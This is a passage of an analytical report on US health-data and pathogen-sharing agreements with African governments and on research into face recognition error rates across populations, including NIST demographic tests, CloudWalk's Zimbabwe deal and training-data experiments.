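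Counts are safer to share than patient files, but they can still reveal a person's diagnosis. If a clinic's dashboard shows 212 HIV patients in the morning and 213 in the afternoon, and only one new patient came in that day, anyone who saw that patient arrive knows the diagnosis. The same subtraction works between two overlapping totals, such as all women and women under 45. Real-time access makes these comparisons easier than quarterly reports do. Data managers can hide small counts, round the totals, delay updates or add small random errors. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer and digital-rights advocate, asked in an interview with ProPublica whether the country's systems can deliver anonymised data at all, a question that Uganda's government had not answered.

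Genga and ProPublica both warn that AI can re-identify people in anonymised health data. AI should at least make linking records easier, because software can match them despite misspellings and wrong dates. But neither cites a test on African health data. ProPublica describes a leak in which records of about 500,000 participants in the UK Biobank research collection appeared for sale on Alibaba. This shows that health data can leak from a well-resourced institution, but not that anyone attached names to the records.

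The danger of a health data file depends largely on what other lists its holder has. In Ghana, according to unnamed sources cited by Agence France-Presse, the United States also wanted a real-time connection between its systems and the biometric database behind the national identity card. English readers have that report through *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026), an article from China's state news agency, so it needs better confirmation. If it is accurate, the United States would have had both the health data and a list of names to match it with.

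### Pathogen samples

Under the specimen-sharing agreements, a government must begin sending samples of a dangerous pathogen, with related data, within five days of an American request. The data can include the pathogen's genetic sequence, the collection site, and the patient's age and sex. The State Department released six of these agreements in June 2026. By October the published agreements covered at least nine African countries, according to *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal* (Imray and Zimba, 2026). Kenya declined to sign one, Devex reported in *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*.

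The template lets the US government pass samples and data to up to ten outside bodies, such as drug companies and university laboratories, to develop tests and treatments. If a product comes "primarily" from a country's samples, Washington will prioritise that country's requests to buy it, after American needs and subject to available funds. Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals*, a July 2026 comparison of seven agreements, points out that a vaccine often combines material from several samples. The United States could then argue that the vaccine did not come primarily from any one country's samples, so it owes no country priority.

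Three of the seven governments, Nigeria, Mozambique and Uganda, won better terms. They must be told who receives their samples, but their agreements also drop the limit of ten recipients. Uganda was promised access "proportional to country needs". Nigeria's agreement goes furthest, with priority access, donated products and a statement that the United States intends to share relevant findings. Every agreement contains benefit-sharing provisions, as the State Department has told critics, but most of these provisions only give the country a place in the queue for access.

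### Whether the data will train AI

African Business presents the AI motive as fact, writing that the Trump administration increasingly ties aid to data that American technology firms can use to train models. It cites the president's promise to lead the world in AI and the general competition for training data, but no clause in any agreement and no official who gave this as the reason. ProPublica is more careful, noting that a whole country's health data could be extremely valuable to companies training models. Both are reasonable inferences about motive. The administration does say that the strategy should make America "more prosperous", and plans to have private companies manage and process the data.

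Uganda's memorandum with the United States does not mention AI. Uganda provides information so that the United States can track the programme's performance and account for the money to Congress. Without Uganda's written consent, the United States is expected not to use the information for other purposes or pass it to third parties other than contractors. The template for data sharing has a similar limit. Training a commercial diagnostic model fits neither purpose, so on an ordinary reading Uganda would have to agree to it first.

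The protection is weaker than it looks, because the memorandum is not binding and contractors may handle the data. The data-sharing agreement refers to delivering health care, which could also cover a model that forecasts drug shortages, or perhaps one that flags patients likely to stop treatment. A contractor that built such a model might want to sell it elsewhere, and Uganda's ownership of the data may not extend to the model.

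Kenya's agreement does not address AI either, according to Genga, who thinks it should because a model can retain what it learned after access to the data ends. Ending access after seven years would not affect a model trained in the sixth year. Human Rights Watch and Public Citizen examined the available memoranda in detail, and neither reports a clause that permits or forbids model training.

Arnold Kavaarpuo, who heads Ghana's Data Protection Commission, complained that the Americans wanted access to "data models" along with dashboards and data dictionaries. The term can mislead, because in database work a data model is a description of how the tables fit together, not a trained AI model.

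The level of detail in the data determines which models it could train. Monthly malaria counts from every clinic would help build a model that forecasts outbreaks, but they would be almost useless for predicting which patient will develop kidney failure. That requires many individual histories, like the veterans' records that DeepMind used. The companies gain little for medical AI if Washington receives only totals, as it maintains, but they could gain a lot if the accounts give access to patient files.

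Uganda's records are also about to become better training material for anyone who uses them. Only 69% of the data fields checked in its annual audit are accurate, and it aims to reach 95% by 2030. The United States plans to spend $113 million on the country's data systems, and Uganda plans to have staff enter 90% of patient visits in real time within two years of the rollout. Uganda could train its own models on these records, but the memorandum does not promise it any.

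The pathogen agreements come closer to permitting AI training. They let outside bodies develop products from genetic sequences, and a company doing that in 2026 would quite possibly use machine learning. But the intended product is a test or a drug, and the company would keep any model it trained along the way.

### Washington's defence

The State Department told ProPublica that the United States is investing billions of dollars in other countries' health systems and expects their governments to spend more too, so that American taxpayers do not finance the programmes forever. Its spokesman, Tommy Pigott, said the US government receives only aggregated, de-identified data of the kind health agencies have used for years against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and no personally identifiable information.

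Pigott may well be right about the kind of data, but the way the US gets it has changed. PEPFAR, the US programme for HIV treatment abroad, used to keep anonymised data in its own systems, separate from government health records. Trump administration officials and others criticised this as inefficient, with some justification, because it meant running two sets of systems. The new agreements instead give Americans access to the national systems. Stephanie Psaki, who coordinated global health security under President Biden, summed up the demand as "just give me the login to your data systems".

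The other argument is that the agreements help control outbreaks. Mich Coker, the senior US diplomat in Zambia, said that a strong Zambian health system protects Americans too, because infectious diseases cross borders. Even critics accept the need for outbreak data. Psaki told ProPublica that containing the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo required data and samples from all nine of its neighbours, five of which had no agreement with Washington at the time. But the United States lost its usual source of such information by leaving the WHO, and outbreak work accounts for little of its spending under the agreements. In Uganda the surveillance and outbreak budget is $5.1 million a year, about 1.5% of planned US funding, although some of the laboratory money would also help with outbreaks.

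### Countries that refused

Zimbabwe's president ordered an end to talks with the United States on a $367 million agreement, a decision made public in February 2026. Nick Mangwana, the government's spokesman, objected that Zimbabwe would share biological resources and data without any guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines, tests or treatments, and that the United States offered none of its own epidemiological data in return. The published pathogen agreements support his first objection, and Human Rights Watch's finding of no reciprocal access to data supports the second. Zimbabwe's government, which had reportedly offered its people's facial data to CloudWalk in 2018, now wanted a share of the products developed from its data.

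After Zimbabwe refused the agreement, US ambassador Pamela Tremont said it would have helped the 1.2 million Zimbabweans on HIV treatment through American-supported programmes, and announced that the embassy would wind down its health aid. Zimbabwe's College of Public Health Physicians urged the government to resume talks, warning of interrupted treatment and drug resistance. In September the United States ended all health assistance to the country.

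Zambia got much better terms by holding out. A leaked draft would have committed it to ten years of data sharing and 25 years of pathogen sharing. The draft also made the agreement depend on a separate deal, which according to the New York Times concerned access to Zambia's minerals. *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (Zimba, 2026) reports that the two governments signed on 8 October 2026 without the data and specimen terms. The United States committed $1.52 billion, about what it had offered a year earlier and roughly 50% more than in the leaked draft.

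So the United States was willing to pay in full without data clauses, at least in Zambia. US interest in Zambia's copper may be part of the reason. Cullinan (2026), in *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement*, notes that minerals talks are continuing separately. US money will still help build and connect Zambia's health data systems. Only an unsigned draft of the agreement is public, so the evidence that the clauses were removed comes from the health minister and press reports.

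African Business also lists South Africa among the countries that rejected an agreement or paused talks, but gives no date, sum or terms.

Ghana turned down $109 million in US aid over five years. The United States had asked for 25 years of citizens' health records and for ten American entities to have access without Ghana's prior approval, according to reports and to Kavaarpuo. President John Mahama said in October that the US had returned to discuss changing or removing the terms Ghana disliked, as the Ghana News Agency reported in *US engaging Ghana to review rejected health compact agreement* (2026). Within two weeks the health ministry was studying a revised proposal. Six members of parliament have since introduced a bill that would require parliament's approval before identifiable medical records or national health databases leave the country, according to The New Statesman (Ghana)'s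 *Ghanaian MPs propose bill to restrict medical data transfers* (2026).

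## Benchmark tests of error rates across populations

When a government trades its population's records for face recognition software, tests can measure how often the software confuses that country's people with one another, compared with people elsewhere. NIST has published such figures since 2017, and CloudWalk is among the companies it tests.

### How NIST runs the tests

NIST takes a developer's finished algorithm, sets one threshold for it, and counts its errors separately by region of birth, age group and sex. To measure false matches, it compares strangers who share all three, because such pairs are the hardest to tell apart. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) cites a US government study in which pairing strangers of the same age, sex and race gave a false match rate (FMR) about a hundred times as high as pairing strangers at random. A supplier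 that quotes an FMR from random pairs therefore understates how often its algorithm confuses people who are demographically similar.

NIST uses region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, which immigration records don't include. It picks countries with little recent long-distance immigration, such as Nigeria and Poland, and avoids countries like France.

Many academic studies set a separate threshold for each group so that every group has the same false match rate (FMR), then report only the misses. Their results therefore don't show the gap in false matches that an operator using a single threshold would still face.

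NIST does not retrain the algorithms on its own pictures. Grother and colleagues point out that suppliers don't normally adapt a system to a customer's local data either. A government that hands over photographs therefore shouldn't expect the copy of the system already running at its border to improve. Any improvement would have to come from a later version trained on those photographs, and the agreement would have to promise that update.

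### What the 2019 study found

Grother and colleagues tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US police mugshots, immigration and visa applications, and border crossings. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. On the good-quality immigration portraits, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women's false match rates were two to five times men's, and children and old people also had more false matches than middle-aged adults.

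NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), an annex to the study, lists each algorithm's false match rate (FMR) by country. These are some results for the first algorithm listed, from the developer 3DiVi, converted from NIST's logarithms. NIST set the threshold to give 3 false matches per 100,000 mugshot comparisons.

| Country of birth | Men aged 35–50, false matches per 100,000 | Women aged 35–50, false matches per 100,000 |
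|---|---|---|
| Poland | 2 | 5 |
| Kenya | 55 | 170 |
| China | 100 | 230 |
| Nigeria | 130 | 280 |
| Somalia | 320 | 2,200 |

Nigerian women had about 130 times as many false matches as Polish men of the same age. Differences in age can widen such a gap further. In *Summarizing Demographic Differentials*, a talk on NIST's follow-up report, Grother (2022) described a Canon algorithm searching 1.6 million border photographs. A threshold that produced one false alarm per 1,000 searches for men aged 30 to 45 produced one in 35 for another combination of age and sex. According to the supplier Verihubs, the follow-up report found error rates that differed about a thousandfold at one threshold. This second-hand figure is believable, since an eightfold difference due to age would widen a 130-fold gap to about a thousandfold.

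The Security Industry Association, a suppliers' trade body, objects in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that these ratios make accurate software look bad, because most of the FMRs behind them are below 1%. This is a fair point for one-to-one checks but not for searches. The Nigerian women's rate in the table is under 0.3%, but if the algorithm compared one Nigerian woman with a gallery of 1,000 others, one comparison at a time, it would return at least one false match in about 94% of searches. For a Polish man and 1,000 other Polish men, the figure is about 2%.

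False non-matches follow a different pattern, and photography seems to explain much of it. In the mugshots, which police take in a standardised way, Black people had the lowest false non-match rate (FNMR) of any group. In the hurried border pictures, people from Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The choice of algorithm mattered more than either difference, with FNMRs ranging from below 0.5% to above 10% across algorithms.

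Some search algorithms, from suppliers including Idemia and NEC, had no detectable gap in false positives between groups. The NEC algorithm was also the most accurate in the study on many measures. Grother and colleagues note that a search system, unlike a one-to-one check, can use its gallery of stored faces to reduce such gaps. A country could use local faces this way to reduce errors without sending them abroad, but this would not help a phone or a passport gate that compares only two pictures.

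### Why Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces

Contrary to the usual pattern, a number of algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. Grother said in a 2022 talk that some had higher false match rates in Europe.

Chinese algorithms did not share other algorithms' difficulty telling East Asian faces apart, which is the best evidence in the study that training data matters. The gap must depend at least partly on how developers build the software, and the obvious difference is that Chinese companies probably train on many more Chinese faces. Grother and colleagues lean toward this explanation. They treat a developer's location as a proxy for the mix of faces in its training data, an idea they trace to a 2011 study.

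A developer's location is still only a proxy for its training data. NIST did not know what data any developer had trained on, and Grother and colleagues state that they did not try to explain the causes of their results. A company in Guangzhou also tests its software on Chinese customers, hears their complaints and picks the design that works best for them. These practices would lower errors on East Asian faces, and they vary with location just as training data does. The reversal appeared in a number of Chinese algorithms, but not all.

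Even if training data fully explains the finding, a government can't infer from it what training on its own ID photographs would achieve, because Chinese developers have presumably had years of access to varied pictures of the same people.

### How wide the gap is now

NIST's table for one-to-one checks, last updated in March 2025, has a row for each algorithm. NIST puts a summary false non-match rate (FNMR) near the front so that readers can look at the more accurate algorithms first.

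The next columns give the lowest and highest FMR among 50 groups (five regions, five age bands and two sexes) and the ratio of the highest to the lowest. Because the groups also differ by age and sex, this ratio could stay large even after a developer had closed the gap between regions.

A later column divides the FMR for East Africa by the FMR for Eastern Europe, so a value of 1 means parity. For each region, NIST takes the geometric mean of ten rates, one for each combination of age band and sex, by multiplying them together and taking the tenth root. Suppose nine of the rates are 10 per 100,000 and the tenth is 1,000 per 100,000. The ordinary average is 109, but the geometric mean is about 16. One extreme group therefore has little effect on this column, though it could determine the worst-to-best ratio on its own. The regional column is better than the worst-to-best ratio for judging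 whether African training data has helped Africans.

NIST also has a table for searches, and its December 2025 guide gives examples of large differences between the rates in it. In one example, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women is about 200 times that for East European women. In another, the FPIR for West African women is about 19 times that for East European women. The guide also marks rates no more than 3 times those for East European women.

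The figures of 200 and 19 are hard to compare directly because the gallery NIST searched had very different numbers of women from each region. When rates are low, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is roughly the false match rate (FMR) multiplied by the number of similar people in the gallery, so dividing each figure by the relative size of its group gives a rough ratio of the underlying FMRs.

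| Women born in | Number in the gallery | FPIR compared with East Europe | Approximate FMR compared with East Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Europe | 27,994 | 1 | 1 |
| East Asia | 94,115 | 200 | 60 |
| West Africa | 10,675 | 19 | 50 |

After this correction, the two gaps are nearly the same. West African women looked much better off mainly because few of them were in the gallery. The estimate is too rough to rank the two groups, since it assumes that the software makes one comparison at a time, that false matches mostly occur within a group, and that women from each region have about the same number of pictures on file.

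A buyer in 2026 can find search software with a threefold gap or a two-hundredfold one, and can't assume the gap has gone away since 2019. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that gaps had decreased by the time of NIST's 2022 draft, although the size of the improvement was hard to measure. Verihubs takes from the same report that the false non-match rate (FNMR) varies more between algorithms than between groups, and concludes that choosing a good algorithm matters more than demographic variation. But that comparison is about misses, and the large gaps are in false matches.

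### CloudWalk's scores and the Zimbabwe agreement

CloudWalk entered NIST's tests under the names MoonTime and Hengrui AI Technology, according to Biometric Update's *AnyVision facial recognition scores among FRVT 1:1 leaders* (2021). NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) covers algorithms submitted under both names in early June 2019, and *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) includes another from Hengrui.

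In March 2021, a MoonTime algorithm led NIST's one-to-one ranking and a Hengrui algorithm led the search ranking. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that CloudWalk again led several search categories. In NIST's *recognito_002*, a results page for a competitor, a CloudWalk algorithm has the lowest miss rate listed for searches of border photographs against 1.6 million visa pictures, failing to rank the right person first in 0.06% of searches.

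None of these scores is relevant to Zimbabwe. The 0.06% figure comes from searches with no threshold, so it doesn't measure false matches. Grother and colleagues observed in 2019 that a developer's main incentive in NIST's tests is to reduce misses overall. A company can top the rankings without narrowing the gap in error rates between Africans and Europeans.

The relevant number is the East Africa to Eastern Europe FMR ratio of each successive CloudWalk version. Other developers' ratios were presumably changing in the same years, so the comparison has to allow for that:

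Relative change = (CloudWalk's later ratio ÷ its earlier ratio) ÷ (others' later ratio ÷ their earlier ratio)

Suppose, as an invented example, that CloudWalk's ratio fell from 40 to 10 while the typical ratio among other developers fell from 40 to 20. CloudWalk's ratio is then a quarter of what it was and the others' is half, so the relative change is 0.5. CloudWalk would have narrowed its gap more than the other developers did, as one would hope if African faces had entered its training data. A value near 1 would mean that it had only kept pace. The rankings and press reports of CloudWalk's success don't include these ratios, so they don't show whether its gap narrowed faster than its competitors'.

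A falling ratio could also mislead. Suppose one version has an FMR of 60 per 100,000 for East Africans and 2 for East Europeans, and the next has 60 and 6. The ratio drops from 30 to 10, but Kenyans are no better off. This could happen with a Chinese company's system, because some Chinese algorithms did worse on Europeans, so the check needs the African rate as well as the ratio.

Nobody outside CloudWalk knows which data trained which version of its algorithms, which also makes the effect of the Zimbabwean data hard to measure. If the company received Zimbabwean face images soon after the 2018 agreement, its June 2019 entries may already include their effect, and there is no earlier version to compare them with. If it was still waiting for the images in June 2022, as the trade press implied, its algorithms that led the rankings in 2021 were trained without Zimbabwean data, and only later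 versions could show a benefit.

NIST's photographs don't represent most Zimbabweans either. The 2019 study covered 24 countries in seven regions, none of them in southern Africa, and the search table's only African region is West Africa. An East African average is a doubtful substitute. In the 2019 annex, 3DiVi's algorithm confused Kenyan men with Ghanaian men about five times as often as with Ethiopian men. The FMR among Somali men was nearly six times the rate among Kenyan men. Kenya may be the closest tested country to Zimbabwe, but that is a guess, and the error rate for Zimbabweans could well lie outside the range of the tested countries. The people in NIST's photographs had also applied for entry to the United States or crossed its border, which most Zimbabweans never do.

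Grother and colleagues advise system owners to measure accuracy on the images their system will handle in use, perhaps with the help of a testing laboratory. Zimbabwe could have asked for such a test without giving CloudWalk any training data. Photographing a few thousand volunteers twice each at a border post would have been enough for a first estimate of the false match rate, since even 2,000 people yield about two million pairs of different people.

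### Tests with synthetic faces

NIST's 2019 study did not include surveillance video, such as footage from cameras in a bus station. Large sets of real surveillance pictures with known identities are rare, so two recent studies generated artificial people instead.

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, produced 50,000 faces with an image generator and used other software to label them by race and sex. They selected a gallery of 167 faces to resemble the US population. They then altered the contrast, brightness, blur, pose or resolution of the search pictures and searched the gallery for 167 people, about half of whom were in it. They repeated this 256 times with ArcFace, a widely used open-source recognition model.

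Blur and low resolution caused the most misses. False positives were most common when the pictures were close to their original quality, because bad pictures get low match scores against everyone, including strangers. Black women tended to have the highest false positive rate and white men often had the lowest. As the pictures got worse, this gap shrank but the gap in misses grew, with women and Black and Asian people missed more often.

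Cuellar and colleagues conclude that even in the worst conditions face recognition beats many traditional forensic methods. Their gallery of 167 is too small to support that much confidence, because police galleries hold millions and false matches become more common as galleries grow. The people who were in the gallery were also easy to find, since each search picture was an edited copy of the stored one, with no ageing or change of hairstyle.

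Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, checked the artificial faces against real ones more carefully. Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, generated 4,991 artificial people across 18 ancestry groups and rendered each as passport photographs, everyday scenes, degraded camera stills and simulated video, for 689,484 comparisons in all. The study tested eight recognition systems, including a commercial product that forensic laboratories use.

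On camera stills and video, European faces produced almost no false matches, while the rate for faces of Afro-Caribbean, South Asian or Southeast Asian ancestry was two to three times as high as the average. The groups that did worst were nearly the same for every system. The newest system was the most accurate on everyday scenes and camera stills, but it had the widest gap between groups on video, measured by the strength of evidence it would report. An upgrade may therefore not narrow the gap, despite the expectation in the 2019 NIST study that more accurate algorithms would have smaller gaps.

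This seems to contradict Cuellar and colleagues, who saw the false positive gap shrink in bad pictures. The results probably differ because the studies set their thresholds differently. Cuellar and colleagues kept one threshold throughout, so poor pictures produced few matches of any kind. Geradts set a new threshold for each type of picture to give one false match per 1,000 comparisons. An operator who lowers the threshold to get results from a blurry camera recreates the conditions Geradts tested, and the gap comes back.

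Geradts also found hardly any difference between groups on passport photographs, which is harder to reconcile with NIST's results on good portraits. Geradts may have found so little difference because any artificial person whose passport photograph was too similar to someone else's had been discarded, which removes the pairs that would cause false matches. This step discarded 70% of the West African candidates from one generator but 26% of the Northern European ones. NIST's finding deserves much more weight here because it comes from millions of real portraits.

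Software of this kind often reports a likelihood ratio in court. A ratio of 1,000 means the score is 1,000 times more probable if the two pictures show the same person than if they show different people. Converting scores to ratios in the same way for everyone overstated the evidence for Indonesian faces and understated it for Northern European ones, with about a fivefold difference between the extremes. The evidence against an Indonesian suspect would be overstated even if the laboratory did everything correctly.

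Geradts tried a remedy that needs no new training data and no record of anyone's ancestry. The software compares each search picture with a panel of 600 faces of mixed origin and adjusts the score according to how closely the picture resembles the 100 most similar ones. On the synthetic video, the ratio of the highest group FMR to the lowest fell from 33 to 12, and misses fell from 53% to 30%. On real faces degraded to camera quality, the ratio fell from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3. But on a set of real surveillance pictures, the same adjustment gave 4% to 7% of different-person pairs a likelihood ratio above 1, wrongly supporting a match. A simpler version of the adjustment avoided this.

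The checks on real photographs confirmed the direction of the bias but not its size. The distortion in likelihood ratios was about as large on one collection of celebrity pictures as on the synthetic faces, and about a third as large on another. Switching to a second image generator roughly halved the distortion.

A country could use artificial faces to test a supplier's system without handing over its citizens' pictures. Such tests can reveal that a system does badly on some group, and they let a tester compare systems or try out remedies. But image generators are also trained on photographs, and they tend to make people from some groups look too much alike. A test on synthetic Zimbabweans would therefore partly measure how few Zimbabweans were in the generator's training data.

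## Training experiments on adding one population's data

NIST can measure how often a supplier's software confuses Kenyans with one another, but it can't tell how much of that confusion comes from the supplier's training pictures. Researchers can estimate this better by training the same network several times with different numbers of people from one group, then testing each version on people who weren't in its training data.

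### How a group's error falls as its data grows

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for a group's error:

error ≈ a·n_g^(−p) + b·n^(−q) + d

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total number from all groups. The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. The second is the part that anyone's examples can reduce, which in face recognition would presumably include errors caused by shadows and turned heads. The last, d, is the error that remains however much data the developer collects, for instance because some photographs are too blurred. The constants a and b set the size of the first two terms, and the exponents p and q set how quickly those terms shrink as examples are added.

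If a developer trains a separate model for each group, b is zero because other people's data can't help. If group membership makes no difference to the task, a is zero because one more example from anyone is as good as one from the group.

Suppose a = 2, p = 0.5 and d = 0.02, and leave out the pooled term for simplicity. These numbers are invented.

| Examples from the group | Part that the group's data can still reduce | Total error |
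|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 4% |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 2.2% |

Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 10,000 cuts error by 18 percentage points, and the next 990,000 examples cut it by only 1.8. On these numbers, a country could get most of the benefit from 10,000 photographs of paid, consenting volunteers, and a national database would add little.

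That conclusion depends heavily on p. When Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to real tasks, p was about 0.5 for telling air transport and birds from cars and horses, but only 0.1 to 0.2 for spotting malignant skin lesions. If p is 0.2 and a is chosen so that the error still starts at 22%, 10,000 examples reduce the error to 10% and a million reduce it to about 5%. The database would then lower the error by nearly five points instead of two. Even in the first example, the last 990,000 photographs cut the error almost in half, which would matter to an operator running millions of searches.

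Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into the fitted values, and one of their experiments shows why. They fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, then used it to choose the mix for a larger training set that would minimise the error on the genre with the higher error. On average this beat an equal split. But when they repeated it with ten different pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

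If a is the same for every group, the formula also implies that the training mix with the lowest average error gives each group a share proportional to (its share of the population)^(1/(p+1)). With p = 0.5, a group with 10% of the users would make up about 19% of the training data. So a company that cares only about its average customer still has a reason to collect extra data from small groups, though it needs data from far fewer than all of their members.

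Adding data can also make a model worse, which the formula doesn't allow for. In a collection of 16,965 skin images, 7,401 came from a single study in which every lesion was benign. Rolf and colleagues tested a model on images from the other studies. It ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 89.0% of the time when its training data included the all-benign study, and 90.5% of the time when that study was left out.

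### When a group's own data makes no difference

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) used chest X-rays, skin images and online comments to test how much the mix of groups in the training data matters. They took a model already trained on the task and trained it further on eleven datasets of equal size, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

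Some groups gained nothing from being included in further training. The chest X-ray model was as accurate on older patients when its further training left them out as when it used only their data. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its further training left that source out. Neither scarcity in the original data nor poor initial accuracy reliably predicted which groups would gain. Alloula and colleagues also tried fitting power laws like Rolf's, but the fits were too sensitive to small changes in the data to be useful.

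Their explanation is that a group needs its own data when the network represents it differently from other groups. They prove a version of this. Take patients with the same diagnosis, and let ε be the largest difference between the two groups in how often the network's internal representation falls in any given region. If developers retrain only the last layer, on two different mixes, a group's accuracy can differ between the resulting models by at most

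2ε + (the difference in overall accuracy)

With ε = 0.01 and equal overall accuracy, changing the mix of training data could not move a group's accuracy by more than two percentage points. In the experiments, the images differed more by the X-ray machine's view of the patient than by age, sex or ethnicity. Balancing the views therefore helped by two or three points, while balancing the sexes or ethnic groups hardly helped.

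None of this work used faces, and group data may well matter for them. When Wang and colleagues plotted a face network's internal representations, the four racial categories formed almost completely separate clusters.

### Balanced and single-group face sets

That plot comes from an early training comparison in *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained a network on a standard collection of 500,000 celebrity photographs, about 85% of them of white people. They trained it again on 590,000 photographs with equal numbers of people in each of four categories, which they call Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African, and then on 7,000 people from one category at a time. The table gives the share of test pairs that each version got wrong. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, so the error rates are far higher than an operator would normally see.

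| Training data | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly white | 7.9% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 15.1% |
| Balanced, 3,500 people per category | 6.1% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| 7,000 people from the tested category only | 6.3% | 9.6% | 8.7% | 9.1% |

Balanced training cut the error on African faces by 40%, and no category lost accuracy. It's less clear how much of this came from the balance, because the new collection also had more people (14,000 against 10,000). It may also have been better in other ways, since errors on white faces fell even though it had far fewer white faces.

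The African-only model was trained on twice as many Africans as the balanced model but did no better on African faces. In Rolf's formula, doubling n_g reduced the first term, but removing the 10,500 non-Africans increased the second by about as much.

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, kept the training set the same size across 89 mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. Five of the mixes were of African and Indian faces. The models trained on them were tested on pairs of photographs, where guessing would score 50%.

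| Africans in training | Indians in training | Accuracy on African faces | Accuracy on Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 58.4% | 74.3% |
| 1,250 | 3,750 | 71.3% | 73.6% |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 74.9% | 74.5% |
| 3,750 | 1,250 | 78.0% | 76.6% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 78.9% | 76.7% |

Adding the first 1,250 Africans to the training data raised accuracy on African faces by 13 points, and adding the last 1,250 raised it by about one. The formula predicts this pattern of shrinking gains. Accuracy on Indian faces hardly follows it, and was highest for the model trained on no Indians. In a separate experiment, where each model was trained on 7,000 people from one category, models trained only on white faces even did better on Asian faces than models trained only on Asian faces, getting 76.4% of pairs right compared with 71.8%.

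Gwilliam and colleagues suspect that the framing of the photographs affected their results. In the Indian and Asian training pictures, the face often filled much more of the frame than in the test pictures, while the African and white training pictures resembled the test pictures. If framing is the reason, a large set of tightly cropped ID portraits might do little to improve recognition of the same people on a street camera.

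They also conclude that training sets with extra African faces equalize accuracy better than balanced sets do. In one prominent example, raising the African share from 25% to 30% reduced the variance between the four accuracies from 13.5 to 8.2 without changing average accuracy. This is weak evidence on its own, because nearly identical mixes in the same experiment differ by several points of variance. The results for heavily African mixes are more convincing. With 3,000 Africans out of 5,000 people, accuracy rose on all four categories, by more than four points for African faces.

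Accuracy was most equal across groups, ranging from 70.2% to 72.1%, when the training mix had 1,250 Africans and 3,750 Asians. Compared with the balanced mix, accuracy on African faces did not improve (71.5% against 71.7%), while accuracy on white faces fell from 80.7% to 72.1%. A government that asked its supplier only for equal error rates could therefore get them with no improvement for its own people.

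Their last experiment compared two ways of adding 12,500 photographs of one category to a base set. One added five pictures of each person already in the set, and the other added ten pictures each of 1,250 new people. Adding pictures of the same people raised accuracy by much more in every comparison but one. A voter roll instead has one portrait each of millions of people.

### Why equal numbers don't give equal errors

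Balancing the number of people from each group does not make their photographs comparable. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, found that the face datasets researchers use as "fair" tests are not balanced on factors known to affect accuracy, and that the number of people or images in a test set isn't one of the main factors. Part of the accuracy gap that remains after balanced training may therefore come from the test photographs.

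A second reason is that an operator's false matches come from a very small part of the score distribution. Suppose the similarity scores of strangers in two groups follow bell curves with an average of 0, and a standard deviation of 0.10 in group A and 0.12 in group B. At a threshold of 0.40, the false match rate (FMR) is 3 in 100,000 for group A and 43 in 100,000 for group B. Group B has 14 times as many false matches, even though the averages are equal and the spreads are close. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, argue that balanced training can improve these averages without fixing the tail, where the most similar strangers are.

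Part of the problem is that ordinary training pulls each photograph towards a central point for that person and away from other people's central points, while a system in use compares one photograph directly with another. Linghu and colleagues added a second objective that compares photographs directly. For each photograph, the network finds the ten most similar pictures of other people from the same group and learns to push them away. They trained on 1.3 million photographs of 28,000 people, balanced across four ethnic categories, and on an imbalanced set. The method narrowed the gaps between groups in false matches and false non-matches more than balancing did, with competitive overall accuracy. So a supplier can reduce confusion between similar-looking faces within a group using data it already has, provided it knows which group each face belongs to.

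Reporting accuracy with a separate threshold for each group can hide gaps between the groups. Linghu and colleagues strongly discourage this common practice, which probably makes many published results on balanced training look better than they are. A finding that balancing nearly closed the gap in accuracy therefore doesn't mean it closed the gaps in false matches that NIST measured, which are as large as a hundredfold.

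### Synthetic faces as training data

If computer-generated faces worked as well as real ones, a supplier wouldn't need anyone's population data. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of synthetic training sets, compares models on the test pairs that Wang and colleagues built. Most synthetic sets gave lower accuracy than real photographs in every category, though one, VariFace, did better than the mostly white celebrity collection. Every set, real or synthetic, favoured white faces. Models trained on synthetic faces usually did worst on Africans, while models trained on real ones did worst on Asians.

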